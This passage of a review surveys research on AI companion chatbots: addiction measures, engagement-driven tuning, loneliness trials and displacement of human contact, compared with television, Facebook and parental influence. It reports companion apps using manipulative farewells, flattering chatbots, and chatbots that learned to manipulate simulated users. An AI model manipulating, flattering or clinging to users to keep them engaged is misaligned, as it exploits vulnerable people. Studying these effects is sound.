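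The researchers found signs of disrupted lives more often in exchanges with companions that acted as coaches (25%) than with romantic ones. The figures for guardians and friends were 19% and 17%. Soulmates and romantic partners more often dominated people's thoughts and routines, in 32% and 29% of exchanges. Coaches may disrupt lives more because people involve them in their work and decisions, where overuse does practical damage. But people whose lives are already going badly may also be more likely to look for a coach.

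The researchers' criteria for signs of addiction are easy to meet. They counted two signs in a post by a woman who wrote that she had sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and distracted at work. Many people in the first weeks of a romance would show the same signs. Human annotators agreed with the language model's labels for addiction about 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people who post in these forums are likely to be unusually attached or unusually unhappy.

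Surveys have similar problems. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of which had surveyed people only once. Studies of compulsive use consistently linked it with depression and loneliness, but a single survey can't show whether the compulsive use came before or after them. Researchers also used "dependence" for different problems. Some meant addiction, as when someone cannot sleep without saying goodnight to a chatbot, while others meant relying on AI to do one's thinking, as when a student cannot write an essay without ChatGPT.

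According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, researchers have at least seven questionnaires for measuring such use, each supported by only a few studies. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that such measures did not match well with whether young adults considered themselves dependent. How often people turned to a chatbot, and how this changed over time, seemed more informative than how long they stayed on it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes between people absorbed in role-play, in a relationship with a companion, and in an endless search for answers. It also cites critics who doubt that the label "addiction" is justified, because there is too little evidence that chatbots stop people from functioning. Their doubt is reasonable for the typical user, but surveys of students are a poor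 way to find the rare person who can no longer function.

### How tuning could create the pull by accident

Some companies have tried to make people use their companions more. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to discard replies that were unlikely to keep them talking. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Yet in the audit two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that had any. Openly pursuing engagement therefore does not seem to explain why some apps use these farewells more than others, although Chai's system may have changed by then.

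A developer could also create the pull without wanting to, because raters judge single replies and warmth is most appealing at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they prefer a warm reply to a cold one 60% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, the warm reply then scores higher by:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

If the same people judged the two styles after a month of use and preferred the warm one only 54% of the time, the warm style's lead would be ln(0.54 / 0.46), or 0.16. Rating single replies would therefore make the reward for warmth about two and a half times as large as rating after a month would. Neither score measures whether the user is sad when the conversations end.

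In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the setting that people rated most highly also made them most attached. A developer who followed only the ratings would therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment. Testing the finished chatbot on real users may not correct this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that short design cycles can hide what happens late in a relationship. In the UK trial, the warm chatbot still led by more than 9 points after five sessions. Nie and colleagues judged versions of Meta's characters by a week of use. They also used opening exchanges for at least a tenth of their training examples because first impressions matter so much, though they tried to balance these with long conversations.

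Measuring return visits instead of ratings would not solve the problem, because people return to what they want even if they no longer like it. Williams and colleagues advise against training on user feedback, after their chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Kirk and colleagues changed a finished model and did not test whether training on ratings makes a model more relationship-seeking. Some of the warmth may come from the ordinary text that models learn from, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* found for flattery. The clingier farewells may also come from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Asking people for their ratings after a month would weaken developers' preference for warmth but not remove it, because the warm chatbot was still 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session.

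## Do AI companions reduce contact with other people?

People can grow attached to an AI companion without seeing their friends any less, for example if they talk to it on the bus or instead of watching television. To find out whether companions displace people, researchers need to measure how much time users spend with others. Most have instead measured loneliness, the feeling of having less company, or less satisfying company, than one wants.

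Contact and loneliness can change separately. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the flattering chatbot had about as much social contact as users of the neutral one, but were less satisfied with it. Someone could also drop their friends for a chatbot and feel content. They would score low on a loneliness questionnaire, even though this is the outcome that people who worry about displacement have in mind.

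### Trials that gave people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT ran with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. The assignment made no clear difference to how lonely people were or how much they socialised. But people who chose to use the chatbot more were somewhat lonelier at the end of the trial, and socialised somewhat less, than those who used it less.

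The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so the link with heavier use does not establish displacement. The people who talked longest may have been those with the fewest social plans, a problem known as self-selection. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start does not remove this problem, because their lives can change during the month.

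The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine versions had reduced users' time with friends by an hour a week, the nine groups would still have looked alike. The average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, which would not take much time away from other people. The UK trial that compared warm and cold chatbots for a month had no group without a chatbot either. Ibrahim and colleagues did have one, but that group did not take the weekly surveys that asked about time with other people.

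Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a questionnaire measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. They also gave similar ratings of how much the activity had helped or harmed their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Most effects in the larger chatbot trials are less than half that size, so this result is mainly evidence against large harms or benefits.

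The researchers also asked participants how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to right then. On days 7 and 14, Replika users averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale and word-game players about 1.5, which goes against the idea that chatbots reduce the desire for company. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The conversations may have reminded people that they like talking, or left them feeling short of real company. The difference may also be a fluke, since the researchers compared several outcomes on several days. They did not count the hours that participants spent with others, so the finding doesn't show whether Replika users had more or less company.

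Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to report that it had helped their relationships more. This might mean that a companion helps people who treat it like a person. However, people who saw humanlike traits in the word games also reported more benefit from them in the first week, so some of the pattern may come from how certain people answer questionnaires.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

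The two-week trial in which a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal also tested texting with another person. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues paired some of the participants, all first-term university students, at random with another new student and had them text each other every day. Only these students became less lonely, according to UBC News, the University of British Columbia's news site. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%.

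The chatbot, "Sam", was a reasonable comparison for the human partners. The researchers told it to listen actively, validate feelings and express care, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, so the human partners' better results were not just due to more texting.

De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have given the human partners an advantage. But the possibility of meeting is part of what a fellow student offers, so it is not obvious that a fair test should remove it. The trial was also too small to show that Sam was useless, because with about 100 students in each group it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.3 SD over the journal.

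Li and colleagues assigned the human contact themselves, so they did not test whether chatbots displace it. Their results do suggest that a new student who texts a chatbot instead of a classmate probably misses out on some relief from loneliness, while one who texts it instead of writing in a diary seems to lose nothing. The harm therefore depends on what people give up for the chatbot when nobody assigns them a task, which a trial like this cannot measure. The first term at university is also an unusual time, when almost everyone is looking for friends, and many lonely older people have no equivalent of a random classmate who is eager to text back.

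### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Panel studies follow people as they make these choices for themselves. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants were surveyed four times, four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

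Repeated surveys show which change came first, which helps researchers check for reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Folk and Dunn tested for effects in both directions, using two measures.

| Measure | Did feeling worse come before more chatbot use? | Did more chatbot use come before feeling worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No |

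Loneliness came before chatbot use on both measures, so the evidence better supports the view that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. The evidence that chatbot use then makes people lonelier depends on a single question about how emotionally isolated they felt. That question may be more sensitive than the other measure, since a general sense of connection changes slowly and may not shift in four months. It may also just be noisier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise caution.

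Even the "yes" in the last column of the table does not prove that chatbots cause loneliness, since a slowly failing marriage could lead someone first to a chatbot and then to isolation. Hedrih notes that Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as break-ups and house moves, but a survey records a break-up only after it has happened. Drop-out also weakens the evidence, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Neither measure counted time spent with other people, and someone can feel more isolated without going out any less.

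### The size of the displacement path

In the second of the two surveys for *Living with AI Companions*, the Stanford panel study of Character.AI users, participants estimated how long they had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week. They chose from six options, ranging from under ten minutes to over three hours.

The researchers then estimated a "displacement path" from chatbot use, through time with people, to well-being. They measured how intensively people used chatbots with seven questions. These covered daily use, how many chatbots someone felt able to confide in, and how sorry they would be to lose them. Each link in the path shows how far one measure differs, in SDs, between people who are one SD apart on the other. The size of the whole path is the product of the links:

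−0.17 (chatbot use to time with people) × 0.14 (time with people to well-being) = −0.024

So someone who uses chatbots one SD more intensively than average would be expected to have well-being about 0.02 SD lower because they see people less, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.05 SD lower. A drop of 0.02 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to below about 51% of the others. Even for someone whose use is three SDs above average, this drop would be only about 0.07 SD.

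Reduced contact with people accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, so the researchers' own figures do not support their claim that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for time with people, the remaining link between intensity of use and well-being was −0.06, more than twice the size of the path through reduced contact. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but that does not mean it is zero.

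The path is small because time with people was only weakly related to well-being in this group, once the researchers had adjusted for well-being a year earlier. The first link, −0.17, is the one that concerns contact, and if chatbots caused it, heavy users would be losing a noticeable amount of time with other people. For anyone who thinks seeing friends matters in itself, whatever its effect on well-being scores, the −0.17 is the more relevant figure.

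The study cannot show what produced this pattern, because the researchers measured both links at the second survey and had not asked about time with people at the first. If a user broke his leg a month before the second survey, saw fewer people, talked to chatbots more and felt worse, his answers would fit the displacement path. The answers of a man who has always kept to himself would also fit, even though he has not withdrawn from anyone.

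The researchers found no significant direct link between chatbot use at the start of the study and well-being a year later (−0.03, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.06). Such a link would have been a stronger sign of harm. When they re-ran the analysis with simulated measures of use that blended the first and second surveys, the link with later well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the first. We would expect this pattern if people use chatbots more while they feel low, but also if chatbots cause harm that comes on quickly and fades.

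Drop-out could also have distorted the results. Most of the people who did not return had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much satisfaction changed.

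To correct for this, the researchers used information such as age and earlier well-being to estimate each person's chance of returning, but no correction can account for what they did not know. The study understates the harm if the people who withdrew furthest into chatbots also stopped answering surveys, and overstates it if people who had made new friends were too busy to reply.

### Users with few friends

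AI companions might have the largest effects, good or bad, on people who have few others to talk to. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once and asked how many friends and relatives they were close to. About 12% of users said they used chatbots mainly for companionship. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say this, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation in that number.

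These companionship users had lower well-being than other users, by about half a point on a seven-point scale when Zhang and colleagues compared people who used chatbots with equal intensity. There was no sign that the gap narrowed or reversed among people with small social networks, as it should have if companions made up for missing friends. In the analysis that included network size, the gap was 0.22 points for a user with an average network and 0.29 for one whose network was one standard deviation smaller.

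Chance could easily produce that difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a formal test that any true difference is negligible, but their estimate is imprecise. For people with small networks, the gap could plausibly be anything from less than a tenth of a point to about half a point. The survey therefore provides no evidence that companions compensate for a lack of friends, but it does not rule it out.

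In the study, more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with small social networks. One additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with about 0.36 points more well-being for users with small networks and 0.14 points more for those with large ones. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reverses this result, stating that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with smaller networks.

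Zhang and colleagues think this pattern may mean that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends. But the same pattern would appear if chatbots helped isolated people most. The measure of intensity may also partly reflect cheerfulness, because it includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots.

Diyi Yang, whose group ran the survey, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." The survey found that people who seek companionship from chatbots feel worse than other users, but a single survey cannot show whether the chatbots are the cause.

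The three-week experiment provides better evidence on whom chatbots affect, though only for flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to test whether the flattering chatbot affected people with weaker social networks more, and found no stronger effect on any main outcome. But their participants were a cross-section of American adults, so probably few were severely isolated.

### Two weeks without AI

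Experiments usually give people a chatbot, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took it away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

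The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD (n.s.) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 SD (n.s.) |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 SD (n.s.) |
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |

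With an effect of 0.18 SD, someone in the middle of the group would end up with more contact than about 57% of the others. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. General well-being and mood did not change detectably.

This is the best experimental evidence so far that using AI reduces contact with people, but it has little to do with companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. When the researchers asked how participants' social lives had changed, some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. People who ask ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of phoning their mothers also miss whatever else they would have talked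 about.

Only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change. Some people said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, but a break from almost any software might have the same effect.

Stopping had the same effect on loneliness however much time people had been spending with AI each day. This also fits poorly with the simplest version of displacement, in which every hour with AI is an hour taken from people, so the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. The effect was larger, though, for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes more of their daily lives.

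Participants knew they were giving up AI and could probably guess what the researchers expected, which could have affected how they reported their own loneliness. The researchers had the control group give up AI for one day partly to reduce this problem. They offered a bonus of $80 for complying for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, which probably helps explain why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the control group did.

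A rough calculation shows how much this uneven drop-out could matter. If the control group had stayed at the same rate, about 37 more of its members would have finished, making up 13.5% of the finishers. To create a false difference of 0.10 SD in loneliness, those 37 people would have to have been less lonely than the ones who stayed by:

0.10 / 0.135 = 0.74 SD

That is a big gap, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a smaller gap could explain part of it.

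Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. The people who stopped may have kept up some of the contacts they had made. They also said they were using AI less than the control group, although data from their ChatGPT accounts showed no clear difference. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

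### The trial that would settle it

In trials, giving up AI assistants for two weeks led people to see each other slightly more and feel slightly less lonely. A flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their social contact than a neutral one did. New students got more relief from loneliness by texting each other than by texting a chatbot. None of these trials shows that AI companions reduce or increase the time their users spend with other people. The main evidence for a reduction is one question in the second Character.AI survey, together with what some users say in interviews.

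A decisive trial would apply Zhao and colleagues' method to companions. Researchers would recruit people who already use a companion app for friendship, romance or emotional support, and pay a random half of them to stop for six months. Those people could keep using ChatGPT for work, but the researchers would need to check that they did not use it as a companion instead. Some would find stopping painful, so the trial would need to offer them support and let them leave.

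Stopping use of a companion may not have the opposite effect of starting, so a second trial should cover new users. The researchers could recruit people who want a companion but do not have one, then give one to half of them at once and to the rest after six months. Both groups would have chosen to use a companion, so self-selection could not explain a difference between them. This trial would also not require anyone to give up a companion they had grown attached to.

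In both trials, the main outcome should be time with other people, measured before, during and after. Researchers could message participants at random moments to ask whom they are with, which is more reliable than asking them to recall an average day. They should pay both groups equally for answering surveys, so that one group does not drop out faster. They should also count people who go back to their companion as part of their assigned group, because removing them would leave out the most attached users, who matter most here.

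A study would need to start with about 2,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, assuming a fifth drop out. Testing whether the effect differs by 0.1 SD between people with few friends and people with many would take about four times as many. That is expensive for a university but not for a company with millions of users. If a company runs the study, outside researchers should control the analysis.

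Even an effect of 0.1 SD could matter. If people's daily time with others had an SD of 90 minutes (an invented figure), a reduction of 0.1 SD would be nine minutes a day, or about an hour a week, which is more time than many friends spend together.

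## How this influence compares with parents, friends, television and social media

Spending an hour a week less with friends is a small loss compared with the evenings that television took up. About one in ten American homes had a television in 1950, and nearly nine in ten did by 1960. Parents and friends also influence people for years, and researchers can't randomly assign parents to measure their effect. Feeds and chatbots could differ from these older influences in the size of their effect or in how they work.

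### Genes, the home and everything else

Children usually get both their genes and their upbringing from their parents, so the fact that a whole family goes to church does not show that the parents taught their children to believe. Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

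Researchers use this to split the differences between people into three parts. One is genes. Another is the "shared environment", which is everything apart from genes that makes children raised together alike, such as their parents' rules and their neighbourhood. The last part, the "non-shared environment", is whatever remains, including illnesses, separate friends, luck and errors of measurement. In the simplest version, the correlation between twins (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no more likeness than strangers) is:

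identical twins = genes + shared environment

fraternal twins = ½ genes + shared environment

The gap between the two correlations is therefore half the genetic part. In *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008) asked female twins in Minnesota how often they prayed, read scripture, went to services and so on. At age 18 the correlation was 0.78 for identical twins and 0.69 for fraternal twins. By this method, genes account for 2 × 0.09 = 18% of the differences in religiousness, the shared environment for 60% and everything else for 22%. The table gives results from the researchers' fuller model, for one group that answered at 14 and 18 and another that answered at 20 and 25.

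| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| 18 | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| 20 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 25 | 46% | 30% | 24% |

At 14, a girl's religiousness depended almost entirely on her family and surroundings, and by 25 genes mattered more. The last row is uncertain, however. The fuller model puts the shared environment at 30% at age 25, with a plausible range of 9% to 49%, but the simple method would put it at 3%.

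Adoption studies offer a more direct test because unrelated children raised in the same home have only that home in common. Any similarity between them therefore measures the effect of their shared environment.

Twin and adoption studies both depend on assumptions. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists several for twin studies, including that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins and that people do not choose partners who resemble them. If parents do treat identical twins more alike, the method overstates the effect of genes. Couples often share a religion and a political outlook, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the method assumes and so overstates the effect of the home. In adoption studies, agencies screen out the worst homes, and the narrower range of homes makes upbringing seem to matter less.

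### What families pass on

The home seems to have little effect on personality. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that genes typically explain 30% to 60% of the differences in personality between people, while the environment siblings share explains none. Siblings raised together are no more alike in sociability or anxiety than their genes would make them.

Political attitudes seem more like religious ones. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) found that family influence on political attitudes grew markedly between ages 9 and 17, when genes made no detectable difference. Genetic influence was sizeable among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and it remained so through adult life. One explanation is that once young adults can choose their own friends,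 courses and newspapers, they pick ones that suit their temperament.

Parents' influence can last into adulthood, though. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 and found effects of upbringing on most of the seven attitudes it measured, with the largest on political orientation and egalitarianism. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* predicted that genetic influence on both attitudes would increase with age, but found no significant increase for either.

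Swedish adoption records give a stronger result. *It Runs in the Family* found that adoptive parents strongly influenced whether their children ran for political office, and described this as hard to reconcile with twin studies of political participation, in which the environment siblings share hardly matters. Part of the explanation may be that a large effect on a few people can account for very little of the variation across a population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of parents run for office and that growing up with one of them doubles a child's chance of running from 1% to 2%. So few children have such a parent that this doubling accounts for less than a thousandth of the differences between people in whether they run.

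Shares of variation also make effects look smaller than they are. The square root of a share gives the effect in standard deviations (SD). If the shared environment accounted for just 5% of the differences in some trait, children from homes one SD apart would differ by √0.05 = 0.22 SD on average. For religiousness at 18, the figure is √0.55 = 0.74 SD. X's ranked feed moved people's political attitudes by much less, 0.12 SD, but it did so in seven weeks rather than 18 years.

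### Harris's case for peers

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), Judith Rich Harris concluded from the personality studies that parents have no lasting effect on their children's personalities, at least within the range of families researchers had studied. She wrote that children would grow into the same sort of adults if they kept their homes, schools and neighbourhoods but someone "switched all the parents around".

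Harris used birth order to argue against the idea that parents, by treating each child differently, make siblings differ instead of making them alike. Firstborns have their parents to themselves for a time and then lose that position, while later children always have a rival who is bigger and knows more. In one set of studies, most mothers admitted to loving one child more, and at least 80% of these mothers named the younger. If such differences shaped personality, birth order should predict it, but Harris cites large surveys in which it does not do so consistently.

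Harris thought that the missing influence was the peer group. Her best evidence is that a child whose immigrant parents speak Polish at home soon speaks English with her classmates, and switches between the two languages as she moves between home and school. Harris inferred that children learn separately how to behave in each setting, and that what they learn from their peers is what lasts. She also pointed to how readily children form groups. In a well-known experiment at a summer camp, researchers divided 11-year-old boys into two groups, which soon became hostile to each other, and one group gave up swearing because the other swore.

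Critics replied that parents demonstrably influence children, and that parenting programmes can change children's behaviour. Harris, in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, answered that each influence works only in its own domain, so a programme for parents changes what children do at home. She also argued that the available data could not rule out a long-term effect of zero, which is true but does not show that the effect is zero.

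The evidence for peer influence is weaker than the evidence against parental influence. Twins generally go to the same school and often have the same friends, so if peer groups made their members alike, this should also appear as an effect of shared environment. In Edge's *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, Harris concedes that her theory of personality development is "still largely untested". She later told Scientific American that the theory was incomplete, though good at explaining how children become socialised. The results on faith and politics also limit her case, because values are a large part of what most parents hope to pass on.

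If her idea of separate domains holds, a teenager who gets used to a chatbot that never disagrees should still know how to argue with his friends. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the separation is imperfect, since people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their contact with other people. An AI companion also differs from a peer group because it has no clique to join and nobody to impress, whereas a feed shows people what others like them wear, mock and admire.

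### An influence that reaches everyone

All of these percentages are easy to misread because they describe differences between people. The forum post *Heritability* gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes are the reason people grow two arms, but if everyone had the same DNA, the number would vary only slightly less than it does now. Similarly, almost everyone who grows up in France learns French from the people around them, so a twin study there would find almost no environmental influence on whether people speak it.

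A widely used assistant could shift its users' opinions in the same direction. Suppose people's opinions on some question range from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Parents push their children in different directions, and these pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. An assistant that everyone uses moves everyone's opinion up by 5 points.

| Influence | Share of differences explained | Change in the average |
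|---|---|---|
| Parents | 5² / 20² = 6% | 0 points |
| Assistant | 0% | 5 points |

A twin study would detect the parents' influence but not the assistant's, although only the assistant changed what the country thinks. The study could also mislead researchers if the assistant replaced some of the parents' influence. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna explain in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that when people's environments become more alike, genes account for a larger share of the remaining differences. Researchers could then conclude that upbringing and culture had become less important, when in fact one cultural influence had become important enough to affect everyone.

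Personalised feeds can make their own influence look genetic in twin studies. Schwaba and colleagues note that standard twin models count an environment's effects as genetic if people's genes lead them into it, as when people born with a taste for thrills end up in dangerous places. Identical twins probably click on similar things, so a feed that learns from clicks will show them similar posts. If those posts then change the twins in the same way, the model will count the change as genetic.

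To detect an influence that reaches everyone, researchers have to compare people exposed to it with people not yet exposed. Harris tried a version of this in the Scientific American interview, arguing that parents today hit their children less and praise them more than their grandparents did, yet adults are no less aggressive and no happier. This is the right kind of comparison for a change that affected a whole society, but Harris's is weak evidence because so much else changed over those decades.

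Researchers can measure a medium's influence better when it reaches some places before others. Brazil's Globo network expanded region by region from the 1960s, showing soap operas whose heroines mostly had one child or none. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that women became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year once the signal reached their area. Parents there were also more likely to name babies after the characters. In the United States, Fox News reached some towns before others, and Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that its arrival added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the Republican vote in 2000. AI assistants became available almost everywhere at once, so researchers will rarely be able to make this kind of comparison.

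### Votes among friends

The largest experiment on friends' influence took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). The site showed most adult users a reminder to vote, with a button for saying they had voted and pictures of friends who had pressed it. About 1% saw the reminder without the pictures, and another 1% saw no reminder.

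The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted. The reminder that showed friends raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, but the one without friends had no detectable effect. The team estimated that the message led 60,000 people who saw it to vote, along with 280,000 close friends of people who saw it. The indirect effect appeared only among friends who interacted often on Facebook and probably also saw each other in person.

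Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, describe a repeat at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout rose by 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend who was assigned to get the banner also made a person about 0.10 points more likely to vote. People had about five such friends on average, so for each voter whom the message mobilised directly, it mobilised roughly two more through friends:

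(5 × 0.10) / 0.24 ≈ 2

The totals are less certain than the percentages because the researchers could match only some users to voting records and scaled up from the 13 states whose records they had. They also could not tell how the friends interacted, such as whether they talked about the election or went to the polls together.

The 0.24-point effect of Facebook's reminder is much smaller than the 2 to 3 points by which chatbots shifted Americans' voting intentions, but the people in the chatbot studies had agreed to a paid conversation and only said how they would vote. Facebook's reminder reached tens of millions of people with no effort on their part. It also worked largely through their friends, so the software used human influence rather than replacing it.

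### What television and the internet displaced

Television is the best precedent for the worry that a machine in the home will keep people away from each other. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television and other electronic entertainment might explain up to a quarter of the decline in American civic life. But the causation could run the other way, since people who stay in watch more television. A 1986 study of Canadian towns, edited by Tannis MacBeth Williams, avoided some of this problem because one town lay in a valley with no reception until the 1970s. Two years after television arrived, residents participated less in community activities, especially sport.

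A 2009 study by Benjamin Olken compared villages on Java with better and worse television and radio reception. Mountains block the signal to some villages but not others, regardless of how sociable the villagers are. Where reception was better, people spent more time on television and radio, joined in fewer village activities and reported less trust in others. So a medium can displace social life even if it doesn't offer conversation or simulate friendship.

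The internet's effects were harder to judge. *Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one or two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate.

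The team later followed up with 208 of the early participants, and *Internet Paradox Revisited* reports that the negative effects had dissipated after three years. In a new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television, those who used the internet more generally did better socially. The gains went to extraverts and people with plenty of support, a pattern the researchers called "rich get richer". Carnegie Mellon News (2001) reported that stress was an exception to the positive findings, and that Kraut saw no consensus yet on how going online affected social life.

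The original study had no comparison group without internet access, so the early decline may have had other causes. The internet also changed. In 1995 few people's friends were online, so newcomers often talked to strangers, but a few years later they could write to friends and family. AI companions will not improve in this way, because having more users does not make them a way to reach friends. The reversal is still a reason to distrust confident conclusions drawn from the first two years of any technology.

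Jeffrey Hall and Dong Liu's review, *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022), found little support for the idea that using social media more led people to see less of their friends and family, even though face-to-face time had declined as social media spread. In an earlier experiment, Hall and colleagues asked people to give up social media for between one and four weeks. Much of the time they had been spending on it seemed to have come out of work, housework and browsing the web. Social media may therefore mostly take up time that people would not have spent with others.

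### Paying people to leave Facebook

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD, and the polarisation of their political views fell by 0.16 SD. Their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly. After the payments stopped, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

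These results fit Hall and Liu's review better than they might seem to. Facebook replaced some time with other people, but much of the time it replaced would have been spent on another screen.

A far larger version ran before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. Those who stayed off for six weeks felt better than those who stayed off for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. This time polarisation did not change detectably. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants had similar or slightly larger effects. Going without ChatGPT or Facebook for a few weeks therefore does not seem to change the average person much.

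When one person quits Facebook, their friends still organise parties on it, so experiments on individuals may miss harm to whole communities. In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin addressed this problem by studying Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, compared with students at colleges still waiting for it. This effect is close in size to the gain from quitting in the 2018 experiment, so there is little sign that experiments on individuals miss a much larger harm to communities. However, Facebook in 2005 was a simple site without a ranked feed.

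### Whom people ask, and whose words they use

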